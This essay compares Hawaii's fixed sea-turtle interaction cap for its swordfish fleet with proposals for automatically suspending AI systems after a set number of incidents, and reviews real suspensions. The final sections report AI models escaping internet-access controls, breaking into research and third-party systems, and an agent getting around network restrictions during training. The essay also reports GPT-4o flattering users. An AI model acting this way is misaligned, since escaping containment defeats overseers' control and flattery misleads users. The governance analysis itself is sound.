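# Automatic suspension of AI systems at a fixed number of incidents, and what Hawaii's turtle limit shows

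## Hard incident limits and the argument for applying them to AI

Since 2004, Hawaii's swordfish fleet has had a fixed annual limit on how many sea turtles it may hook or entangle. The original limits were 17 loggerheads and 16 leatherbacks, and reaching either one closed the fishery for the rest of the calendar year (Federal Register, 2004). The loggerhead limit ended in 2020, but the leatherback limit still applies. By 27 May 2026, the fleet had hooked or entangled 8 of the 16 leatherbacks allowed that year, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery Interactions with Leatherback Sea Turtles* (2026).

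Could a similar rule work for AI? Someone would count the harmful incidents a deployed AI system causes, and the system would go offline once the count reached a preset number, regardless of what anyone thought of it at the time.

*Bycatch* means animals that fishers catch while trying to catch something else. The Hawaiian limit counts *interactions*, and one interaction is one turtle hooked or tangled in a line, whether or not it dies. A *hard cap* is a fixed number of counted events at which an activity must stop, with no further decision required.

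An *AI incident* is an event in which the operation of an AI system caused harm. A rule can also cover near misses, but it has to say so explicitly because existing definitions disagree. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the OECD and the EU AI Act limit the term to harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes harm that nearly happened. The paper also leaves open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, a problem that doesn't arise when counting turtles. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which incidents can occur, such as hooks set, miles driven or tasks run, and the *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure. A *suspension* takes a deployed system out of use, temporarily or permanently. A *rollback* replaces a deployed model with an earlier version,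 so that users keep some service while the suspect version is offline.

### Reporting, judging and stopping

A call for "incident rules" for AI can mean any of three quite different things.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report serious incidents to an authority. A report may lead to a suspension, but the duty to report does not itself require one.

A power to suspend lets an official or a company halt a system after weighing the case. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an invented example in which journalists discover that political operatives are using agents built on a company's model to destabilise a small country. The head of the company's security team escalates the matter, an emergency meeting follows, and the company cuts the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, with exemptions for users such as emergency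 services. The company has a playbook ready, but at each step a person could still decide otherwise.

An automatic trigger removes that step. When the Hawaiian fleet reaches a limit, regulations require the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS, also known as NOAA Fisheries) to close the fishery, as NMFS's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Hawaii Shallow-Set Pelagic Longline Fishery; Court Order* (2018) restated. A few AI proposals also use automatic triggers. In a scenario from *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), a model whose average toxicity score crosses a preset threshold rolls back to the last version that passed its tests, and a safety lead must sign off on the repair. *Policy Cards* (2025) lists three events for a medical triage agent, including issuing a prescription on its own, any of which triggers a rollback plan. These are only proposed designs, and they respond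 to a measured score or a single event, whereas the turtle limit adds up harms over a year.

The Hawaiian fishery has all three arrangements. An observer on every trip records each interaction. NMFS's biological opinion, its formal finding on whether the fishery jeopardises a protected species, allows for a certain number of turtles of each species to be taken. If the fleet exceeds that number for any species, NMFS must reopen the finding and consider tighter rules, but it uses its judgement about whether to adopt them. Only the hard cap closes the whole fishery automatically. NMFS's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Sea Turtle Limits in the Hawaii Shallow-Set Longline Fishery* (2020) removed the loggerhead cap but kept the requirement to reopen the finding, so the fleet's total loggerhead interactions can still trigger a review but no longer close the fishery automatically.

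### If-then commitments

The closest equivalent to a hard cap in AI policy is the *if-then commitment*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. His main example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish.

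Like an if-then commitment, an incident cap ties a response to a condition, but the condition is harm that has already occurred rather than a capability that testers find, ideally before anyone is harmed. One scheme can include both. Transformer's *What would evidence based AI policy* discusses a proposal by prominent researchers for a blueprint that would match policy responses to conditions, including capabilities and "specific demonstrated harms".

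Karnofsky himself doubted that the idea extends this far. He wrote in the Carnegie Endowment paper that risks which build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that noticing and reacting to them may work better than committing in advance. This is a fair objection to capping kinds of harm that nobody has met yet, but it is much weaker when the kind of harm is familiar and only its frequency is uncertain, as in 2004, when everyone already knew that longline hooks catch turtles.

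### The case for a number fixed in advance

The argument for applying hard limits to AI starts with companies' incentives. A company that keeps its system running keeps the revenue, while much of the harm from an incident falls on users or bystanders. If it withdraws the system, it risks losing income, damaging its reputation and possibly being sued. O'Brien and colleagues add that competitors who care less about safety may overtake it.

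Each additional incident is usually small enough to look tolerable, and that judgement may be correct. In its 2020 rule, NMFS conceded that the leatherback's long-term survival was "precarious", yet its modelling showed no detectable effect from the Hawaiian swordfish fleet for roughly forty years. The same could be true of each of several fleets whose combined effect was serious.

Someone with the power to suspend operations faces the same choice after every incident. Suspension brings a certain and immediate loss, while the latest incident looks much like the one before, so waiting for one more seems reasonable after five incidents and still does after fifty. Fixing the number in advance takes the choice away from that person. People must still choose the number, and they may face pressure when they do, but they choose it before anyone knows when the limit will be reached.

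A cap can also limit the harm if a safeguard fails. The 2004 rule required large circle hooks and mackerel-type bait, based on experiments in the Atlantic. NMFS expected the results to carry over to the Pacific, but it described the turtle limits in the Federal Register as a precaution in case they did not. AI developers are in a similar position when they release a system whose safeguards have been shown to work only in testing.

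Several writers on AI want firmer limits for similar reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic's framework for leaving interim measures to the discretion of company officers. It called for an explicit threshold for pausing development and conditions for withdrawing a model already in use. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further and concludes that companies should pause. It describes commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and observes that models have since done or nearly done these things. The essay illustrates drifting standards rather well, but it is a weaker guide to action because its hypothetical commitments never went through any debate about where the limits should be.

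A cap should also change behaviour well before anyone reaches it, because every incident uses up part of the allowance. Suppose a fleet with a cap of 17 expects ten interactions a year, arriving at random. On 1 January its chance of being closed that year is about 3%, and one early turtle raises the chance to about 5%. If the fleet instead stands at 15 with two months to go, one more turtle raises the chance from about 50% to about 81%. Carelessness therefore adds more to the risk of closure as the allowance runs down. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* made a corresponding claim about company policies, that the prospect of a pause creates urgency about the protective measures that would avert it.

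A single boat has less incentive to avoid turtles than the fleet as a whole, because it keeps its own catch while the whole fleet shares the losses from a closure. The 2020 rule added trip limits, which send a vessel back to port after two leatherbacks or five loggerheads. An AI cap would have the same problem if it pooled many companies building on the same model, but not if it covered only one company's own system.

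It is hard to say how strong the effect is in practice. Interactions in Hawaii fell by about 90% after 2004, but the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *Pelagic FEP Amendment 10* (2020) attributes the drop to new hooks and bait, which the same rule introduced along with the caps. The AI evidence comes mostly from one insider. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's if-then framework had produced better defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its restrictions) than it would otherwise have built. He attributed most of that to a publicly declared goal that the leadership supported, and little to the threat of a stop. This explanation may be right, but it also supports his case for the revision he led, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause.

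### The case for discretion

The same post contains the fullest argument against rigid rules from someone who once promoted something close to them. Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes the wrong action harder later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but otherwise makes the right action harder. Staff may then follow only the letter of a requirement they think unreasonable, and outsiders may turn against safety measures in general.

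Karnofsky's most troubling claim is that when reaching a limit is costly, the measurements used to decide whether it has been reached become less reliable. Declaring that a model had crossed certain capability lines would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky reports enormous pressure to find that its models had not crossed them, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the same perverse incentive and on balance prefer candour about constraints to a commitment that nobody will keep. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a related warning from the governance researcher Schuett that, because a pause is so expensive, companies have strong reasons to comply only superficially.

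One of the critics commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that nobody has committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". That seems right about voluntary policies, and it suggests that someone other than the operator must set the cap. Part of Karnofsky's case also wouldn't apply to a legal cap, because it concerns a company that slows down alone while its rivals carry on.

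Putting an incident cap into law would still corrupt measurement, because people would be tempted to leave incidents unrecorded. A commenter on the 2004 rule raised this concern about fishermen. NMFS replied in the Federal Register that it would not depend on their reports, because it intended to put an observer on every swordfish trip. Identifying a hooked turtle also requires little interpretation. Deciding whether a chatbot's advice caused an injury requires much more, so an AI cap would need both independent observers and incidents clear enough for them to count.

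Another objection is that a raw count does not separate a dangerous system from a heavily used one. A system with 10 incidents in a million tasks reaches a cap of 10, while another with 9 incidents in ten thousand tasks stays under it, even though its incident rate is ninety times as high. Hawaii's original rule partly avoided this problem by also limiting the fleet to 2,120 shallow sets a year, a set being one deployment of the line. Deployed AI systems rarely have a limit on use, and their use can multiply within months. Defenders of a raw count can answer that the total is what matters to the people harmed, which is a good answer for some harms.

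A cap also applies however much disruption a suspension would cause. O'Brien and colleagues stress that customers come to depend on a model, so they recommend a range of responses, from blocking particular users to full shutdown. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2026) similarly called the turtle limits "highly disruptive" to a fishery that supplies about half of the domestic swordfish market, and in *Modernizing Fisheries Management* (2026) it proposed ending closures under the leatherback cap. But a cap can also automatically trigger a smaller response, such as a rollback or the loss of one feature.

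Finally, a fixed limit may suspend a system over mild incidents but not after a grave one. When the fishery closed in March 2019, all 17 loggerheads had been released alive, according to the trade site Saving Seafood, though a turtle released alive can still die of its injuries. The Council's scientific committee later called the deaths that the fleet caused "trivial" for the population. Failing to suspend a system after a grave incident is worse, and a cap of 17 allows it because a single disaster adds only one to the count. Drafters can partly address this by listing events that stop the system at the first occurrence, as *Policy Cards* does, and by leaving regulators free to act before the cap is reached.

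Most of these objections apply to badly designed counts, and better design can answer many of them. The pressure on whoever decides whether to suspend a system is harder to remove as long as the operator makes that decision. The best reply for defenders of discretion is to give the decision to an independent regulator that has access to the facts and loses nothing by suspending the system. Where no such regulator exists, and the harm is familiar, frequent and roughly equal across cases, the argument for a fixed limit is stronger.

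### What a rule has to settle

Anyone drafting a cap for AI can draw on the Hawaiian record and on the shorter history of AI systems that companies and governments have already taken offline. The drafter then has six decisions to make:

1. Which harms count, and whether near misses are among them.
2. Who counts, and how they learn of incidents that the operator would rather not report.
3. What the number is, and whether it should vary with exposure.
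4. What stops at the limit: the whole system, one feature, one version or one customer's use.
5. What to do if users move to another provider and the harm moves with them.
6. Who may reopen the system, and who may change the limit.

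## How Hawaii's turtle limit worked, 2004 to 2019

Hawaii's swordfish boats fish with longlines. Each longline has a main line that carries roughly a thousand baited hooks on shorter branch lines. Crews set the line near the surface at night, usually with light sticks to attract the fish. Regulators call this shallow-setting, to distinguish it from the deeper sets that Hawaiian boats make for tuna. The fishing grounds lie north and northeast of the islands, often 500 to 1,000 nautical miles from port. Fishing picks up in October and peaks in March, according to the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *Amendment 10 to the Fishery Ecosystem Plan for the Pelagic Fisheries* (2020).

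Young loggerheads and swordfish gather along the same ocean fronts and eddies, and their seasons overlap. Twenty-six of the fleet's 29 loggerhead interactions in 2005 and 2006 fell between January and March, according to the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *Regulatory Amendment to the Pacific Pelagics Fishery Management Plan* (2006). A count that starts on 1 January therefore starts in the months with the most loggerhead interactions.

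### The 2004 rules

The fishery reopened in April 2004 after a three-year closure that followed lawsuits over turtles. Boats had been using J-shaped hooks baited with squid. These were replaced by circle hooks, whose points curve back towards the shank. In the Atlantic trials, circle hooks with mackerel-type bait had cut loggerhead interactions by 92% and leatherback interactions by 67%. Crews also had to carry tools for removing hooks from turtles.

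The ceiling of 2,120 shallow sets a year was about half the fleet's historical average. NMFS divided the sets equally among interested permit holders as certificates, which they could sell to one another. The caps of 17 loggerheads and 16 leatherbacks matched the numbers that NMFS expected the fleet to hook in a year, and it expected three of the loggerheads and two of the leatherbacks to die.

The number of turtle interactions equals the number of hooks multiplied by the interactions per hook. The certificates limited the number of hooks, the new hooks and bait lowered the interactions per hook, and the caps limited total interactions. NMFS dropped the ceiling on sets at the end of 2009, before the fleet had ever reached it, and from then on only the caps limited the total.

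### From a hooked turtle to a closed fishery

The observer on each trip reports every interaction to NMFS by satellite phone, and the agency adds it to the year's count. When the count reaches either cap, the agency's regional administrator formally determines that the fleet has reached the limit, and the agency must close the fishery. In *Pacific Island Fisheries; Closure of the 2019 Hawaii Shallow-set Pelagic Longline Fishery* (2019), NMFS stated that it had "no discretion to take other action".

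NMFS then notifies permit holders and vessel operators directly. When crews receive the notice, they must immediately take all their longline gear out of the water. Boats with a Hawaii longline permit may not shallow-set north of the Equator for the rest of the year, but they can change their gear and fish for tuna. The count goes back to zero on 1 January.

The count depends partly on small conventions. The 2006 total of 17 loggerheads included two hard-shelled turtles that observers could not identify. In 2012 the fleet hooked the same loggerhead twice, and NOAA Fisheries' *Sea Turtle Interactions in the Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery* (2020) lists it as two interactions. With a cap as low as 17, a difference of two turtles can determine whether the fleet may fish for the rest of the year.

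The original 2004 procedure was slower, giving permit holders at least a week's notice before a closure took effect. This became a problem in 2006, the first year the fleet came near a cap. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Closure urged for longline fishery* (2006) reported that the boats had hooked 15 loggerheads by mid-March and that the Council had asked the Secretary of Commerce for an immediate closure. The fleet was hooking about one and a half loggerheads a week, so another week of fishing after it reached the limit of 17 would probably have taken it over. The Council also feared that a single boat might hook several at once.

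The Council wanted to act quickly to avoid exceeding the limit, which would have obliged NMFS to reopen its biological opinion on the fishery, according to Environment Hawai‘i's *Swordfish Fishery Is Shut Down After Reaching Limit on Loggerhead Takes* (2006). NMFS suspended the notice period by emergency rule and made the change permanent in 2007. Immediate closure was practical only because the observers now carried satellite phones, which let the agency reach every boat at sea. An AI rule that gave an operator a week to comply would have the same weakness as the notice period, and a much larger one if the system handled millions of tasks in that week.

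### The four closures

NMFS closed the fishery for the first time at 7:09 a.m. on 20 March 2006, when the count of loggerheads reached 17. NMFS's *Fisheries off West Coast States and in the Western Pacific* (2006) ordered crews to pull in their gear and end their trips. The agency reached each boat through the observer's satellite phone and later reported that the fleet had not exceeded the limit. Environment Hawai‘i attributed the sudden rise in the count to the bands of water that loggerheads travel along, which were narrower than in 2005 and packed the animals more tightly together.

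The second closure came on 18 November 2011, after the fleet reached its cap of 16 leatherbacks, according to NMFS's *Western Pacific Pelagic Fisheries; Closure of the Hawaii Shallow-set Pelagic Longline Fishery* (2011). Environment Hawai‘i (2011) reported that NMFS also announced that the boats would have to stop catching bigeye tuna, the obvious alternative to swordfish, across a large part of the Pacific from 27 November. The swordfish closure lasted 44 days, compared with 287 in 2006, entirely because the fleet reached a cap later in the year.

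In 2018 the fishery closed without reaching a cap. The loggerhead limit had risen to 34 in 2012. The fleet had hooked 33, one short of the number that would have closed the fishery, when a court approved a settlement on 4 May that shut it for the rest of the year. NMFS put the order into effect through *Pacific Island Fisheries; Closure of the 2018 Hawaii Shallow-Set Longline Fishery* (2018), dated 8 May.

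The settlement also restored the limit of 17 loggerheads, and the fleet reached it on 19 March 2019. NMFS closed the fishery at 9:50 that morning. NOAA Fisheries' tally gives 17 loggerheads for 2019, while Amendment 10 gives 20 and does not explain the extra three where it reports the figure. They may have been on lines already in the water when the fishery closed, since crews still had to haul those lines in and any turtle on them would count. The records may instead have been corrected later, since the two sources also differ by a turtle or two for 2005 and 2014. If the extra turtles were on lines already in the water, even an immediate stop comes too late for harm already under way, and a limit that must never be exceeded has to trigger slightly below the true maximum.

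### The yearly record

The table below gives the loggerhead figures from Amendment 10, with leatherbacks added from NOAA Fisheries' tally.

| Year | Sets | Hooks | Loggerheads | Loggerheads per 1,000 hooks | Leatherbacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2004 | 135 | 115,718 | 1 | 0.009 | 1 |
| 2005 | 1,646 | 1,358,247 | 10 | 0.009 | 8 |
| 2006 | 850 | 676,716 | 17 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 2007 | 1,569 | 1,353,761 | 15 | 0.011 | 5 |
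| 2008 | 1,595 | 1,460,042 | 0 | 0.000 | 2 |
| 2009 | 1,761 | 1,694,550 | 3 | 0.002 | 9 |
| 2010 | 1,872 | 1,835,182 | 7 | 0.004 | 8 |
| 2011 | 1,474 | 1,505,467 | 12 | 0.008 | 16 |
| 2012 | 1,364 | 1,476,969 | 6 | 0.004 | 7 |
| 2013 | 962 | 1,074,909 | 6 | 0.006 | 11 |
| 2014 | 1,338 | 1,470,683 | 14 | 0.010 | 16 |
| 2015 | 1,156 | 1,274,805 | 13 | 0.011 | 5 |
| 2016 | 727 | 796,165 | 15 | 0.019 | 5 |
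| 2017 | 1,005 | 1,083,216 | 21 | 0.019 | 4 |
| 2018 | 420 | 486,013 | 33 | 0.068 | 6 |
| 2019 | 312 | 374,487 | 20 | 0.053 | 0 |

A few of the published rates don't match the counts beside them. The 2005 rate matches a count of 12 loggerheads, which is NOAA Fisheries' figure, and the 2006 rate matches a count of 15, which leaves out the two unidentified turtles. The counts in the table give rates of 0.007 for 2005, 0.025 for 2006 and 0.010 for 2015. Amendment 10 combines the last quarter of 2007 with 2008 to protect confidentiality.

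The number of hooks explains little of the variation in loggerhead catches. The fleet set the most hooks in 2010 and caught seven loggerheads. In 2018 it set about a quarter as many and caught 33. If turtles took hooks independently and at a steady rate, the variance of the yearly totals would roughly equal their mean, which was about 12 from 2005 to 2018. The actual variance was more than five times the mean. Turtles come in clusters, so the average yearly catch is little help in predicting how soon the fleet will reach the cap in a bad year.

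The fishery's highest rates per hook came in 2006, 2018 and 2019, when closures limited fishing to the first months of the year. The fleet usually meets the most loggerheads in those months, so the rates are higher than they would have been over twelve months.

NMFS scientists found no unusual shift in where the boats fished, and no apparent change in their gear or bait, that would explain the rise in hooked loggerheads by 2017. They saw a possible explanation in Japan, where the number of loggerhead nests rose from 2,064 in 1997 to over 10,000 in 2008 and a record 15,396 in 2013. Most of the turtles that the fleet hooked in the winter of 2017–18 were about three to ten years old, so they could have hatched during those good nesting years. The link was still unproven when the Council finished Amendment 10 in 2020. If it is real, the fleet hooked more loggerheads partly because the species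 that the cap protected was recovering. A count of AI incidents could also rise because more people were exposed to a system, even if the system had become no worse.

The table also shows that closures depended on where the limit was set. The fleet hooked 16 leatherbacks in both 2011 and 2014, but the fishery closed only in 2011, because by 2014 the leatherback cap was 26.

### What the gear did and what the cap did

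The number of loggerheads caught per hook fell by 90% between 1994–2001 and the period from May 2004 to March 2007. The leatherback rate fell by about 85%. A later analysis, with data up to 2014, put the reductions at 95% for loggerheads and 84% for leatherbacks.

The Council is almost certainly right to credit the hooks and bait. A cap limits how long the fleet can fish, but it doesn't directly reduce the number of turtles caught per hook. The Atlantic trials had also found a large reduction in interactions when only the gear changed. The prospect of closure may have made some captains more careful, but no one has measured that effect separately.

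Rules to protect seabirds also weaken the before-and-after comparison. *Turtle Bycatch Mitigation in the Hawaii Longline Fishery* notes that these rules introduced night-setting and blue-dyed bait for swordfish boats in June 2001, and that either could have affected turtles. The study concludes that nobody can attribute the improvement to any single factor with certainty. The seabird rules make it harder to separate the effect of hooks from that of bait or night-setting, but they give no reason to credit the cap.

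By a rough estimate, the 2006 closure prevented perhaps two or three loggerhead deaths at most. In 2005 the fleet hooked three loggerheads after the end of March, so the same pattern in 2006 would have added about three, plus any hooked in the last days of March. Between 1994 and 2002, 74 of the 170 loggerheads on record came after March, and that pattern would have added about 13. The estimate of deaths uses the 2004 expectation of three for every 17 loggerheads hooked. The closure probably spared some leatherbacks too. These estimates don't account for fishing that moved elsewhere, or for care that captains took earlier because they feared a closure.

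### Deaths after release

Between 2004 and 2019, observers recorded that two of 193 loggerheads and none of 104 leatherbacks were dead when crews brought them to the boat. The Council has emphasized this record. After the 2018 closure, it said 99% of the turtles were released alive. Samoa News published the statement as *Closure of Swordfish fishery underscores Sea Turtle management success* (2018).

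A swallowed hook or trailing line can kill a turtle after its release, so the gear left on it matters a great deal. Nobody follows most released turtles, so deaths have to be estimated. Between 2004 and 2018, crews removed all the gear from about 85% of loggerheads but only 42% of leatherbacks. Leatherbacks in this fishery are typically four to six feet long, too large to bring on board, so crews have to work on them over the side, whatever the sea conditions.

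Amendment 10 gives estimates of leatherback mortality from 14% to 29%. At those rates, the 104 leatherback interactions would mean 15 to 30 deaths, though observers saw none. The 2004 expectation for loggerheads was three deaths in 17 interactions, which would mean about 34 deaths in the 193 interactions. That expectation predates most of the data, so the figure is only a guide to the scale. A cap on turtles found dead at the boat would never have closed this fishery. The rule counted every interaction, so it did not have to wait for deaths that observers could not see.

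### What the closures cost

In 2006 the fleet made 47% fewer sets than in the years on either side. Its catch was 37% lower and its revenue was 46% lower. The catch fell less than the number of sets because the boats had fished through part of the best season. Revenue fell further than the catch, probably because the closure brought all the boats home at once. They flooded the market, so prices dropped, and some had to wait to unload because there was too little space to ship the fish.

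The Council estimated that each set brought in $3,099 of net revenue. At that rate, the fleet lost about $2.3 million on the roughly 760 sets it did not make in 2006, minus whatever the boats earned from tuna in the meantime. The fleet had used only 40% of its certificates for the year.

The 2019 closure had similar effects. Environment Hawai‘i's *Swordfish Fishery Closes Early Again After Hitting Loggerhead Catch Limit* (2019) reports that many boats never got to set their gear, although their owners had already bought bait and light sticks and flown in crews. The manager of the Honolulu fish auction told the Council that nobody was losing a job but that the fishers were losing time. Roger Dang, whose family owned more than 20 boats, wrote that large buyers on the US mainland who had just agreed to replace some imported swordfish with Hawaiian fish had lost confidence in the supply. These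 witnesses had an interest in a higher cap, and Dang blamed the agency's delay in finishing its new biological opinion. Still, the complaint about reliability is plausible, and it would apply to any business that built a product on an AI model that might be unavailable for nine months.

The fleet also shrank, from 35 boats in 2006 to 11 in 2018, but the cap does not explain the timing well. Revenue peaked in 2007, the year after the first closure, and the number of hooks peaked in 2010. Hooks then fell by almost half between 2012 and 2016, when the caps were higher and the fleet never reached one. Some people close to the fishery did blame the cap. In 2020 a NMFS scientist told the Council that no one wanted to pay to equip a boat for swordfish under the threat of a closure, as Environment Hawai‘i's *Wespac* reported. That threat may well have kept boats away after 2018, but explaining the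 earlier decline would require comparing what the same boats could earn from tuna.

### The quarrel over the cap

The Council's main criticism was that the cap did nothing until the fleet reached it, even if the rate of interactions rose sharply, and then closed the whole fishery at once. According to its minutes of August 2019, the Council asked for a way to detect a rapid build-up early. Its eventual solution was the limit on interactions during each boat's trip.

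The events of 2018 support this criticism. A few boats accounted for most of the loggerheads that winter, and the rule did nothing to restrain those boats in particular. The whole fleet kept fishing until it was one turtle short of the cap of 34. But a second measure could have filled the gap the Council described, so the gap was no reason to remove the cap. Observers were already phoning in every turtle, which provided the information needed for an early warning. In 2006 the Council itself had suggested warning boats of a likely closure so that they could plan around it. The Council's judgement about the cap was not always good. In October 2017, after more than a decade of fairly stable numbers, it made removing the caps its preliminary choice, and interactions jumped two months later.

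Conservation groups saw the closures as the part of the system that worked. "Closures are the only proven technology that works to reduce sea turtle deaths", Robert Ovetz of the Sea Turtle Restoration Project said in 2006. Later data show that he was wrong about the hooks. When the fleet reached its limit in 2019, David Henkin of the environmental law group Earthjustice said in Turtle Island Restoration Network's *Hawaii Closes Longline Fishery for Interacting with Endangered Sea Turtle Limit* that this was a testament to the "existential threat" the fishery posed to loggerheads. Reaching the limit doesn't show this, because a fleet can reach a low limit quickly while the population grows, and NMFS's modelling put the growth of the North Pacific loggerhead population at about 2% a year.

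The fishery's numbers gave the groups a better argument. Good hooks reduce the number of turtles caught per thousand hooks, but after 2009 no rule limited the number of hooks. If the fleet had set as many hooks in 2018 as in 2010, and had caught loggerheads at the 2018 rate all year, it would have hooked about 125. That is too high as a forecast, because the 2018 rate comes from the worst months for turtles. But even a third of that number would have exceeded the cap of 34, and the cap was the only rule then in force that would have required the boats to stop.

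## How deployed AI systems have been suspended so far

Companies and governments have stopped AI systems several times since 2023. In each of the best-known cases, someone reviewed what had happened and decided to act, and no preset number of incidents triggered the stop. These stops came between two and a half hours and about three weeks after the first known harm.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

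Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had issued Cruise's permits and could suspend them if it found that the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public. It suspended them on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Part of the delay arose because the department did not receive the full recording of the crash until 13 October. Cruise staff had met its officials the day after the crash, but the department later said that they showed footage only up to the moment when the car first stopped. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate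 concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On either account, the officials left the meeting without knowing about the dragging.

The order covered only driverless operation, so Cruise could still test its cars with a person behind the wheel. Two days later the company took its driverless cars off the road in every other city too. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software behaved after a crash.

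The department set no end date for the suspension. To get its driverless permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the department that its cars were safe, and it never did. Cruise resumed supervised driving in a few cities in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December and later absorbed what was left of the company.

The department had first tried a smaller measure. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, it asked the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated. Cruise agreed, and the reduced fleet was still operating in October.

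### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, and users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and approving of decisions to stop taking medication.

OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT stayed online throughout, and OpenAI never brought back the flattering version.

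This system was easier to stop than the others because OpenAI had a working older version ready, users lost nothing they valued much, and the company's reputation was suffering more each day it waited. There is much less pressure to tolerate one more incident when so little is lost by stopping.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's manner was slightly off, according to an account the company published on 2 May. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company went ahead. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. A cap on incidents would not have caught the problem either, since nobody had yet listed flattery as something to count.

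### The national blocks on Grok

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds into the social network X. At the end of December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted, and users began asking it to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

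Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, about twelve days after the surge began. Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines a few days later. The Malaysian regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices, and it found that their replies relied too heavily on users to report the images. X had limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

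After xAI promised further safeguards, the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks later in January, and Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February on condition that it could block Grok again if the problem returned. Each block applied only within that country, so the chatbot kept running elsewhere. The blocks put pressure on xAI, but so did investigations in Britain and California that began in the same week, and it is hard to say which of them produced the change.

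### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 stopped only internal research and training. During the September pause, ChatGPT and the interface that other businesses use to access OpenAI's models ran as usual, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The pauses are still useful to anyone designing a cap, because OpenAI has published how long several of the steps took.

In early July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal service failed on 4 July and the security response began the next day, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI disclosed the breach later that month.

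OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes what the company stopped after the breach. OpenAI immediately halted its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reopened a restricted route for running code fairly quickly, then cleared the remaining work one job at a time.

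The August announcement also revealed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and feedback, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. One reason was the July breach, and the other was preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's own safety framework. The pause was therefore partly a response to harm and partly closer to an if-then commitment.

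OpenAI also set a rule for future alerts. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible compromise between discretion and an automatic trigger, because people still decide, but with a deadline and a default of pausing.

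A month later OpenAI took far longer than 30 minutes to stop a training run. On 20 September an agent in the run got around its network restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours later, more than two hours after the review began. 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, reported that the emergency plan called for the run to end automatically, but it did not, and the team was then confused about whether to pause it. An automatic trigger that nobody has tested under real conditions may leave people worse off than an explicit duty to decide, because they may assume that the trigger has already stopped the system.

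OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, and announced this on 25 September. The company dates the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap, and carrying out further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Instead of restarting the run that had gone wrong, OpenAI planned to begin a new one with more training against that kind of behaviour.

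On 28 September, OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI's researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. This decision too was based on a judgement about the model as a whole, not on a count of incidents.

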